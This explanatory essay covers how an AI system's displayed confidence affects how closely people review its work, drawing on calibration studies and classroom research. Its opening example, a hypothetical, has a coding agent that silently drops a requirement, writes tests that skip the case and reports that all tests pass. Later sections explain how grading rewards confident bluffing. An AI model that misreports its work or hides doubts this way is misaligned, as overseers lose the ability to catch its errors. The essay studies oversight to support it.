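# How a learner's displayed uncertainty changes the oversight it receives

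## Learners, overseers and displayed uncertainty

Displayed uncertainty is any sign of doubt or confidence that a learner gives, such as a stated probability, a hedge like "I think", a question, a pause or a gesture. Teachers use these signs to decide which pupil needs help. The overseer of an AI system, meaning the person or AI model that reviews, corrects or grades its work, uses them too. Careful checking often takes longer than the system took to produce the output, so overseers check selectively. The system's apparent confidence is one of the easiest cues for them to use, but relying on it is difficult because it comes from the system under review.

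### One request, two reviews

A developer asks a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code) to make an installer pick the newest version of each software package. The specification requires the agent to handle "epochs" appropriately. An epoch is a number that some packaging systems put in front of a version, as in 1:2.0, and it takes priority over everything after the colon. Version 1:2.0 therefore counts as newer than 3.0 if the agent keeps epochs, but older if it strips them. Both designs are coherent, and the specification leaves unclear which one the developer wants. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) use a requirement much like this one in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* to test whether agents know when to ask for help.

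Suppose the agent stops and asks. The developer sees that the specification is vague, searches the company's package list, finds forty packages with epochs and replies that epochs must stay. This takes four minutes. The developer spends the next six checking the comparison function, because the agent was unsure about it, and requesting a test that includes an epoch.

Now suppose the agent strips the epochs, writes tests that contain none, and reports that version comparison works and all tests pass. The developer skims the change, sees the passing tests, asks for a clearer variable name and accepts the code after three minutes. The developer spends the other seven minutes on a different agent's work. The summary doesn't mention the decision about epochs, so nobody considers whether it was right. If the team then writes an upgrade tool that uses the function, the tool will rely on the same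 wrong assumption. *CONTRA* (2026), a paper on clarifying questions in code generation, gives this as a main reason for asking early: later development builds on the mistake, which then takes more work to correct.

Proceeding without asking is sometimes the better choice. If the company had used no packages with epochs, asking would have taken four minutes with no benefit, and Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent with fifty questions per task is slower than manual work. As a middle course, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published guidance on model behavior, suggests replacing a trivial question with a stated assumption that the user can correct. "I stripped the epochs; tell me if you need them" takes a few seconds to read and still shows the user the decision.

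Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists the reasons the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops on its own. The most common, at 35%, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories.

### From internal state to oversight

The developer never saw the agent's doubt itself, only what the agent wrote. Between the doubt and its consequences lies a chain of five links:

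1. **Internal state.** The agent's processing favours one reading of the requirement strongly, weakly or hardly at all.
2. **Display.** The agent asks, hedges, states an assumption or reports success.
3. **Overseer's belief.** The developer forms an impression of how sure the agent is and how likely the code is to be right.
4. **Overseer's action.** The developer answers, reads closely, skims, corrects or accepts.
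5. **Effect on the learner.** The agent's next step changes, or, if the developer's reaction becomes training data, the model itself changes.

Information can be lost at every link in the chain. An agent can be in real doubt and write nothing about it. A reader can take "probably" to mean 55% or 85%. For this reason, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, treat the first three links as separate quantities. To measure perceived confidence, they ask native speakers for a lower and an upper bound on how likely the AI seems to think its answer is correct, since a hedge conveys a range and readers disagree about where that range lies. A developer who notices the doubt may still have no time to act on it. The chain is also a loop, because a correction changes the state from which the agent produces its next display.

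A display can change four things about oversight, including its amount (ten minutes rather than three) and its timing. The developer got involved before the code existed in response to the question, and afterwards in response to the report of success. Agents can also deliberately change when review happens. Anthropic describes a Plan Mode in Claude Code that shows the user the whole plan before any action, so that the user judges the overall strategy instead of approving steps one at a time.

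Displayed uncertainty also changes the content of oversight, and can do so while the amount stays fixed. One review examined the comparison function and the other a variable name. A well-aimed question may even draw attention away from a fault elsewhere in the same code change that the agent has no doubts about.

The last of the four is the overseer's judgment of ability. A developer may take the question as a sign of care or weakness, and may think well of the agent that reported success until the fault appears. This judgment lasts beyond the task and affects how closely the developer reads the next change and whether the agent is allowed to run without approval.

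### Displayed uncertainty, internal uncertainty and calibration

A learner's internal uncertainty is the probability of its being wrong that is implied by its internal state, whatever it says. Researchers can estimate this in a language model from the probabilities it computes for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). On a multiple-choice question, they take the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to add up to one. Suppose the result is 0.55 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.05 for D, and the model writes that it is 95% sure the answer is A. Its internal uncertainty is then 45% and its displayed uncertainty is 5%.

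In a free-form answer, no single token's probability shows how confident the model is, so researchers sample several answers to the same question and group those that mean the same thing. The more the answers scatter across groups, the less sure the model is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use both methods in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) and warn that neither yields the true uncertainty. Token probabilities can be too high or too low.

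A learner can display uncertainty without words. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, built a robot that learns to sort objects into bins by watching a person do it. Each time the person picks up an object, the robot looks towards the bin it predicts the person will choose. The speed of the movement is the maximum speed multiplied by the probability the robot assigns to its prediction, so a slower glance signals more doubt. The designers set the relation between the robot's display and its internal state by formula, whereas any match between a language model's hedges and its internal state has to come from training.

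Calibration is the match between a learner's stated confidence and how often it is right at that confidence. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. An overseer who trusts the stated confidence expects 10 errors and gets 30. These are confident errors, meaning wrong outputs shown with high confidence. If the model is instead underconfident, and 90 of 100 answers given at 60% confidence are right, the overseer wastes effort checking sound work.

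The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, we group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If we add 100 answers given at 60% confidence, 60 of them right, to the 100 overconfident answers, the overconfident group has a gap of 0.20 and the new group has a gap of 0. The groups are equal in size, so the expected calibration error is 0.10.

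Whether a display matches the internal state is a separate matter from calibration. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for this match and scores a response of $L$ sentences as

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left|\mathrm{dec}(s_l) - \mathrm{conf}(s_l)\right|$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ is how decisive a sentence sounds to people and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the model's internal confidence in it. If one sentence sounds 0.9 decisive at an internal confidence of 0.6, and another scores 0.5 on both, the average gap is 0.15 and $F$ is 0.85. Faithfulness does not guarantee accuracy. A model with an internal confidence of 95% that writes "95%" and is right half the time reports its state perfectly and misleads its overseer anyway. The remedy there would have to change the internal state, since the wording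 is already faithful to it.

A learner can be well calibrated and still give its overseer no help in choosing which answers to check. Suppose a learner states 70% confidence on each of 100 answers and gets 70 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but an overseer with time for 40 checks has to pick answers at random and will find 12 of the 30 errors on average. Another learner also gets 70 right, but states 90% on 60 answers (54 right) and 40% on the other 40 (16 right). It is just as well calibrated, and an overseer who spends the 40 checks on the low-confidence answers will find 24 errors. Overseers therefore need learners to state lower confidence on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

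Developers have included versions of these ideas in their guidance for models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to display its uncertainty faithfully, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI starts from the listener and asks its model to voice uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Ranking confident errors last makes sense because they give the overseer no reason to check. Current models often fall short of these aims.

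### Training on grades

A grader is an overseer whose scores train or rank the system. The developer who corrects the epoch handling and moves on is an overseer but not a grader, but may become one by also clicking a thumbs-down button, if the company uses the clicks in training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Some ratings come from people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes workers who choose between responses, and OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Because people cannot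 rate millions of responses, developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. They also use language models to grade responses directly.

Graders usually score a response as a whole, so the wording of a doubt affects the grade along with the substance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest case, a test that awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. The paper compares the model to a student who bluffs on an exam. Graders' preferences can also discourage expressions of doubt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes reward models that learn human raters' preference for confident, fluent answers.

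Displayed uncertainty also has a less obvious effect on training, because it influences which outputs reviewers check. Suppose there are 100 hedged outputs and 100 confident ones, with 30 errors in each batch. Reviewers check 80 of the hedged outputs and 20 of the confident ones, catch every error in those they check, and pass everything else. On average, they mark down 24 hedged outputs and 6 confident ones, so the hedged batch scores 76% and the confident batch 94%, although both are equally good. An update that favours higher-scoring outputs will then favour the confident tone, and 24 confident errors will go into training marked as correct. This can happen even if the system has no intention to deceive and the reviewers sensibly focus on outputs that express doubt.

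Training can also have the opposite effect. Anthropic constructs ambiguous situations for its model and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. Because asking is graded, how often the model asks depends partly on what the graders rewarded.

### Why classrooms are a useful comparison

A teacher with 30 pupils and a 50-minute lesson has an average of 100 seconds for each, and has to guess who is lost, largely from what pupils show. Huang and colleagues write that human students look confused, nod along or fidget during the lesson, whereas people teaching a robot typically cannot see what it has learned so far. Like the teacher, a developer who supervises several coding agents at once has to divide limited time among them.

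Pupils also control part of what they show. A pupil can nod without following, or hold back a question to avoid looking slow, though a long hesitation is harder to hide. Language models are similar in that training shapes the wording users see, while users often can't see the underlying token probabilities. Education researchers have studied who asks for help, how well teachers read their pupils, and how a teacher's expectations affect a pupil. They have followed the same teachers and pupils over months, long enough for a teacher to form a judgment of a pupil's ability and teach differently because of it. The comparison with language models is weaker where pupils are influenced by pride or by their classmates.

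## Whether an AI's expressed confidence reflects what it knows

An overseer who reads "I'm fairly sure this is right" learns something only if the wording depends on the model's internal state. In 2026, researchers tested whether it does. They also tested whether the internal state governs what a model does, such as answering, declining to answer (abstaining) or handing the question to a tool (delegating), and whether words of confidence or doubt change those actions once they appear in the text the model is working from. One of these links can hold while another fails. For example, a model might abstain at sensible moments but describe its confidence badly, or it might act on a sentence of doubt that is unrelated to its chances of being right.

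### Internal confidence and the decision to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B to answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The models had to reply with a single number, without writing out any reasoning first.

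The models first had to pick an answer to every question, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its choice. They rescaled these probabilities to match accuracy, using 1,000 other questions. Then they asked the same questions again and let the models decline. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose to 69.1%.

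GPT-4o's original confidence predicted which questions it would abstain from answering. A 10-percentage-point rise in confidence cut the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and at 77% confidence the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text.

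GPT-4o's abstentions were still only a rough guide to what it knew. It got 637 questions right when it had to answer and 300 when it could decline, so it could probably have correctly answered about 337 of the 566 it declined. That is about 60%, compared with 69% for the questions it attempted. The prompt encouraged this caution by warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

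To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed Gemma's confidence using activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The pattern was the difference in Gemma's average activity between two sets of 25 questions, all of which it had answered correctly. In one set, Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and in the other it barely did. On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

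The swing shows that this pattern controls abstention. But the pattern may reflect a plain inclination to abstain as well as confidence, because the researchers chose the questions partly by how attractive abstaining was. In their statistical analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the real answers. But Gemma always gave the most probable option, so that shift is nearly the same as the outcome it is supposed to explain.

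The models also responded when the researchers told them how sure they had to be, though they did not take the number literally. GPT-4o's behaviour fitted the rule

$$T = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

where $C$ is its confidence in percent and $T$ is the instructed threshold at which it abstained half the time. At 80% confidence, $T$ is about 46, so the model declined half the questions even when the instructions asked for only 46%. Under an instruction to abstain below 80%, it needed a confidence of nearly 99% to be as likely to answer as not. Gemma hardly abstained at all under the same prompt until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers tried 20 rewordings to find one that worked. An overseer who writes "ask me if you are less than 80% sure" is therefore setting a different bar for each model.

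In a separate request, the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence by picking one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the probabilities did, and the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Even so, the ratings helped predict abstention in all four models after the researchers controlled for the probabilities.

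Kumaran and colleagues conclude that a model's probabilities and verbal ratings each reflect part of a richer internal state. Gemma's activity just before it answered explained 58% of the variation in its probabilities and 39% in its verbal ratings. When either measure was predicted from this activity, adding the other measure as a predictor barely improved the prediction.

A richer state is not necessarily accurate. Researchers often measure how well a signal separates right from wrong answers with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemma's internal activity scored 0.59. The model's sense of confidence drove its behaviour but was only loosely related to whether it was right.

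### Doubt written into the reasoning

Words can also change what a model does without changing what it knows. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, stopped reasoning models just before the end of their reasoning and added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model then continued and either answered or called a tool. The text before the added sentence was identical in both cases, so the sentence explains any difference in what followed. The 18 experiments covered nine open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, each tested on two sets of 1,000 multi-step questions.

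Adding a sentence of doubt to a model's reasoning led to more delegation than adding a sentence of confidence in all 18 comparisons. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points, ranging from 1.3 to 66.5. In two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points. Stopping and restarting the reasoning without adding a sentence had almost no effect.

To find out whether these changes helped, the researchers ran each model without the tool. They counted a change as well targeted if it led the model to delegate a problem it had failed alone or answer one it had solved alone. A median of 42% of changes met this standard. Random changes would also score below half, because 72% of the changes were towards the tool and the models could solve most problems without it, so most random delegations would be unnecessary. The real changes did better than a matched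 set of random ones by a median of only 2 points. Results ranged from 18.8 points better than random for Qwen3-4B to 7.9 points worse for Gemma4-E2B, both on the same task.

Part of this result is built into the design, since a model that obeys every sentence cannot also be selective. The experimenters added their sentences without regard to whether the model was right, so any selectivity had to come from the model itself. With no added sentence, the models delegated more often on problems they failed than on problems they solved in 17 of the 18 experiments, by a median of 5.6 points. They therefore had a little information about which problems they would fail, but the changes caused by the added sentences reflected little of it.

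Doubt can also prompt a model to correct its work. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four models solve maths problems step by step, stating after each step how confident they were in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each solution, and Theron checked 30 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 28. At the first error, Theron replaced the model's stated confidence with either 95% or 10% and let the model continue. For comparison, Theron did the same at sound steps in correct solutions.

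| Model | Model's own confidence in the step at its first error | Errors repaired after 95% / after 10% | Sound solutions still correct after 95% / after 10% | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 21.2% / 27.5% | 92.6% / 89.1% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 10.6% / 20.8% | 81.8% / 68.8% | 56.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.3% | 4.7% / 8.4% | 69.7% / 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 2.0% / 24.5% | 93.8% / 75.7% | 44.6% |

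The inserted 10% confidence helped every model repair errors but also made each one spoil some sound work. Doubt does more good than harm only when the proportion of doubted steps that are wrong exceeds a break-even share. For Llama, doubt increased the repair of errors by 10.2 points and reduced the preservation of sound steps by 13.0 points, so the break-even share is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. When Theron also told the models to recheck their work if their confidence fell below 50%, Phi-4 repaired 38.5% of its errors, but Llama kept only 53.4% of its sound solutions. An overseer who asks "are you sure?" may also lead a model to spoil sound work, although Theron tested inserted percentages rather than questions from a user.

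The models' stated confidence gave almost no warning of an error. Confidence in the solution so far fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's first errors, and at no more than 1.6% of the other models'. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.561. The models also didn't combine the uncertainty of successive steps. Three steps at 95% each imply about 86% for all three together, but the models mostly repeated the figure for the latest step. Compared with the product of its step confidences, Qwen's confidence in the whole solution was about 9 points too high.

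These models are small and lack the training in long reasoning that newer systems get, so larger models may monitor themselves better. Theron also did not check whether the models' token probabilities fell at the errors, so the models may have detected a problem that their stated percentages did not reflect.

### What hedges and percentages convey

A model usually shows doubt through hedges unless someone asks for a percentage. A reader could misjudge the model's confidence because it uses hedges in its own way, for instance writing "perhaps" whenever it is 80% sure. An overseer could learn how confident the model is when it uses each hedge, if it used them consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. The researchers estimated each model's internal confidence from repeated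 samples, then averaged it for each hedge over the sentences that contained it.

Within one kind of task, a hedge's average confidence predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with an error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29 when the researchers applied the averages to a different task. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so the choice of hedge was a weak sign of how sure the model was.

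Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When the researchers left out unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Larger models used their hedges more consistently but distinguished less between them. Readers also disagree about what a hedge means, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the confidence a statement conveys as a spread of probabilities.

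Some overseers can read a model's reasoning as well as its answer, and might look there for signs of hesitation. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, searched the reasoning of seven models for phrases associated with high or low probability on the final answer. In a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, "options hmm" was associated with higher confidence and "subtract" with lower. "Really stuck" was associated with lower confidence, as a reader would expect, but "I am unsure" was not among the influential phrases. Many phrases strongly linked to confidence had little link to accuracy.

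The researchers also argue that the phrases cause the confidence, because telling models to avoid them reduced calibration error in most cases. This evidence is weak, because telling models to use the phrases also reduced calibration error in five of the seven models, including one whose accuracy fell from 66% to 25%.

Stated percentages did much better on short trivia questions. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 questions and had them give a probability with each answer. They dropped one disputed question and corrected seven right answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, since these would have looked like overconfidence. The stated probabilities then reached an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. These figures are rough because DeepSeek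 made only nine errors and Sonnet only eight.

Those scores measure how well the probabilities rank answers, and the probabilities themselves were less reliable. DeepSeek's probabilities were close to its accuracy when it gave them along with its answers. When the researchers asked afterwards how likely the same answers were to be true, it gave an average probability of 78%, although 91% of them were right.

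They then kept the answers fixed and asked again in two equivalent ways, once with a paraphrase and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The average score moved by 0.043 to 0.084, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. If an overseer checked every answer below 0.8, rewording the question would change whether four to nine of the 99 answers were checked, when only eight or nine of the 99 are wrong.

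### How the results fit together

Stated confidence tracked correctness well for trivia answers but hardly at all for maths steps. The studies differ in too many ways to identify one cause. Meyer and colleagues used newer models, and recalling a fact is a different task from judging a step in a long derivation. Timing may also matter, because Theron's models rated their work while still producing it, and writing a step may make a model more likely to treat it as correct. Theron suggests showing the model its own unfinished solution in a fresh prompt, without the percentages, and asking whether it is correct. If the model does better there, writing the solution was interfering with its judgment.

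The results suggest that models often hold some usable information about their own errors but express only part of it. Kumaran and colleagues found more information about confidence in Gemma's internal activity than in either of its outward measures. The models in *Nudgeability* delegated slightly more where they needed help, but a single uninformative sentence overrode much of that tendency. The information can also be limited. With an AUROC of 0.59, there is little for better wording to convey, and a model cannot report an error it has not registered.

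A model can also repeat the same wrong answer consistently. In the trivia study, four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight recurred unchanged in all three further samples. Any method that infers internal confidence from agreement between samples would count the model as certain of those answers. The stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than this agreement did, with an AUROC above 0.93 against 0.79 or less. Stated confidence can therefore be the better signal, at least when the alternative is agreement among a handful of samples.

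### When the overseer sees only the words

When a model expresses confidence in words, the most reliable signal is whether it hedged at all. The overseer can learn little from the choice between "probably" and "I think", and the meaning of that choice may change with the task. When a model gives percentages, the ranking of its answers is more useful than the exact figures, so an overseer can reasonably check the lowest-rated answers first. How much work this saves depends on how accurate the ranking is on the overseer's own tasks. A cut-off such as 80% is meaningful only for one model, one kind of task and one wording of the question, and the overseer has to set it by checking a sample of that model's answers.

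A model's expression of doubt may cause the request for help that follows, so the two may amount to only one sign of trouble. In *Nudgeability*, the sentence of doubt caused many of the tool calls. The same mechanism can hide problems if graders who favour confident wording train a model to express doubt less often, because the model may then also ask for help less often, even on problems it still fails.

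Asking the model again also has limits. A model that gives the same answer four times may be repeating one misconception, and a model may abandon correct work when an overseer expresses doubt. A lack of expressed doubt deserves the least trust in long, multi-step tasks. Theron's models reported at least 95% confidence on average at the step where they first went wrong, so those percentages would have given a reader no reason to stop there.

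## How much attention a display of uncertainty attracts

*Help-Seekers and Silent Strugglers* (Calarco, 2014) describes a maths test in a US fifth-grade classroom. Jesse, a working-class student, frowned at question 5 and tapped his pencil. The teacher noticed him while walking round the room and gave a quick explanation. He kept frowning, but the teacher had stopped looking. Ellen, a middle-class student, put up her hand, called the teacher's name and asked about the same question. She got the same brief answer, but when she asked a follow-up question, the teacher came over and talked her through the problem. Ellen got the question right, while Jesse blamed himself for not understanding it.

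Both children, Jesse and Ellen, showed doubt and got some help. Jesse's frown got him help only when the teacher happened to be looking at him, while Ellen's questions brought the teacher back.

### Who asks for help in a classroom

The sociologist Jessica Calarco spent three years in one suburban elementary school, following a group of students from third to fifth grade. She visited at least twice a week for about three hours and interviewed teachers, parents and students. Zubrzycki (2011) reports in *Middle-Class Students Seek and Get More Help* that the group had 56 students and that Calarco counted their requests for attention during the last six months. All 56 were white, so she could compare social classes without race also varying. She called a family middle-class if at least one parent had both a four-year degree and a professional or white-collar job.

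Middle-class students asked for help more often than working-class students, and for more kinds of help, including clarification, information and checks of finished work (Flynn, 2012, *Supporting Equality in Education*, a summary of Calarco's research paper). The middle-class students called out, walked up to the teacher and sometimes interrupted. Some watched the teacher and raised a hand only when she turned their way. Working-class students more often raised a hand and waited, or waited for the teacher to come to them, and rarely asked a second question when the first answer left them confused.

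The students had learned these habits at home. Middle-class parents told their children there was no harm in asking. Working-class parents worried that teachers might find questions disrespectful, and told their children to work hard and manage alone. But Calarco never saw a teacher reprimand a student for asking.

Students who stayed silent about their confusion could be reprimanded. Two working-class students, Sadie and Carter, could not work out what a worksheet meant by "find the patterns". Several middle-class classmates had the same trouble, but they asked for help and finished. Sadie and Carter argued in whispers while the teacher circled the room. After fifteen minutes they were the only pair still working, and the teacher, mistaking their confusion for poor effort, told them to work better together. They had lost time and missed an explanation. Calarco found that students who didn't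 ask for help often finished later or made more mistakes.

Teachers at the school wanted to help everyone, but with large classes and little time, they responded to the students who made their needs obvious. Teachers also affected how much doubt students showed. When teachers said they welcomed questions and walked round looking for signs of trouble, working-class students became more willing to ask.

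This evidence comes from one school, and Calarco doesn't claim that the pattern holds elsewhere. The study also can't show how much of the middle-class students' faster and more accurate work came from the extra help, since middle-class children tend to start school ahead. But it shows how help can go to the students who ask for it most effectively, even when others need it as much.

Teachers can look for unspoken signs instead of waiting for questions, but the signs are easy to confuse. A sidebar to Calarco's article describes work by the computer scientist Sidney D'Mello, who used cameras and seat sensors to study students' posture. Absorbed students and frustrated students both leaned forward. The absorbed ones leaned further, coming slightly off the backs of their chairs, a difference that a teacher glancing across a room could easily miss.

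### Spending a limited number of checks

People who review AI output have limited time, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that their capacity does not grow when agents produce more code. One response is triage, using the available checks on the outputs that look most doubtful.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and its reviewers have time to check 200. If they choose at random, they can expect to find a fifth of the errors, or 20. Suppose also that 70 of the errors are among the 200 outputs with the lowest confidence. Reviewers who check those outputs find 70 errors, which would take 700 random checks on average.

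Triage by confidence saves the most work when errors are rare and concentrated in a small set of low-confidence outputs. Suppose 480 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong and the team can tolerate only 50 errors. Reviewers then have to find 430 errors, so even a perfect ranking would require 430 checks.

One weakness of the method is that nobody checks 800 of the outputs. Reviewers can't tell from their checks whether 30 errors remain or 300 unless they audit some outputs at random as well as the doubtful ones.

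### How much review current signals save

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a question and another model's answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right. On 1,953 test responses, its estimates reached an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the answering models' own stated confidence. Adding or removing hedges such as "maybe" changed the estimator's AUROC by less than 0.02, so it draws on more than the signs of doubt a human reader would notice.

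Hayes and colleagues then calculated how much human review the estimates would save. Reviewers who start with the lowest-rated responses have to check 79% of all responses before the set is 95% accurate. The paper gives 100% for random order, which would make the saving 21 percentage points.

That baseline looks too high. About 48% of the test responses were wrong. If reviewers correct every error they see, checking a random 90% should leave just under 5% wrong, so the saving is closer to 11 points. Most of the remaining review is needed because so many responses are wrong. Even with a perfect ranking, reviewers would have to check about 43% of all responses. The benchmark questions were deliberately hard, and a system that makes fewer mistakes could save a larger share of review.

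Another study used only what the agents displayed. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, ran 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. A simple rule accepted verdicts at or above a confidence threshold $\tau$ and sent the rest to a human reviewer. The reliability of agent and reviewer together is

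$$R(\tau) = c(\tau)\,a(\tau) + \bigl(1 - c(\tau)\bigr)\,a_h$$

where $c(\tau)$ is the share of verdicts the rule accepts, $a(\tau)$ is the agent's accuracy on those, and $a_h$ is the share of reviewed cases that people get right. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed if they could be 95% confident that its reliability was at least 76%.

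GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To pass, GPT-5.4 had to send 147 of the 375 test cases (39.2%) to a reviewer, while Sonnet had to send 111 (29.6%).

Sonnet needed fewer reviews because its confidence better predicted its mistakes. In the first half of the cases, 83.7% of the more confident half of its verdicts were right, so the less confident half contained about 70% of its errors. For GPT-5.4 the share was about 62%, and a random half would contain 50%. Both signals are useful, but they are much weaker than in the example above, where a fifth of the outputs contained 70% of the errors.

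| System | Accuracy without review | AUROC of stated confidence | Cases sent to review | Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system still passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 75.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 76.0% |
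| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | did not pass |

Across the 16 systems, accuracy barely correlated with the quality of the confidence signal (−0.12). A developer who switches to a more accurate model may therefore get one whose confidence signal is a worse guide to what needs review.

Gemini-3.1-Pro produced only five different confidence values. No threshold between them was good enough, so the procedure sent every case to a person.

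Coarse values also explain why Qwen needed far more review than MiniMax, even though Qwen's confidence ranked its answers better. The nearest usable threshold gave Qwen an estimated reliability of 87.4%, above the 76% target. The gap between Sonnet and GPT-5.4 could likewise shrink or grow at a different target.

No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, and the last column of the table shows how much the results depend on this assumption. If reviewers got only 75% right, Sonnet would still pass but GPT-5.4 would not. Triage makes the assumption less safe because it sends reviewers the cases that the agent found difficult, and they may find many of them difficult too.

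### Doubt that nobody acts on

In these calculations, a low number automatically sends a case to a reviewer, but in many systems a doubt is only a sentence in a long log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together. In 14 of them, an agent voiced doubt, for example by writing "please verify", and no other agent acted on it. In another 29, an agent or a checking tool flagged that something had gone wrong. A response followed in 34 of the 95 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none of these responses fully removed the error.

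The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often expressing doubt prevents one. Claude also annotated the sample, and no human checked its labels. Still, the 14 runs resemble Jesse's test in that a sign of trouble was present and nothing obliged anyone to respond to it.

An agent that stops and hands its case to a person is harder to ignore. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the decision to escalate as a choice between two costs. Acting wrongly costs $c_w$, and escalating costs $c_\ell$ in the reviewer's time. An agent that believes it is wrong with probability $p$ should escalate when $p\,c_w > c_\ell$. If an error costs $50 and a review costs $5, the agent should escalate whenever $p$ is above 10%.

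The paper finds that escalation habits vary substantially between language models. Two agents that are equally likely to be wrong may therefore get different amounts of human attention, much as Ellen and Jesse did, because one asks more readily.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research in which people engaged more with an AI system's output when verifying it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A warning is therefore likely to get more attention if it comes with the relevant evidence.

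### The Tetris experiment

The estimates of saved review assume that attention helps once the learner receives it. An experiment by Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) gives a reason to test that assumption. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, they asked people to train an agent to play Tetris.

The agent learned through TAMER, a method in which a trainer watches the agent place each piece and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict this feedback for every possible placement and chooses the placement with the highest prediction. It receives no reward from the game, so the quality of its play depends on the trainer's feedback.

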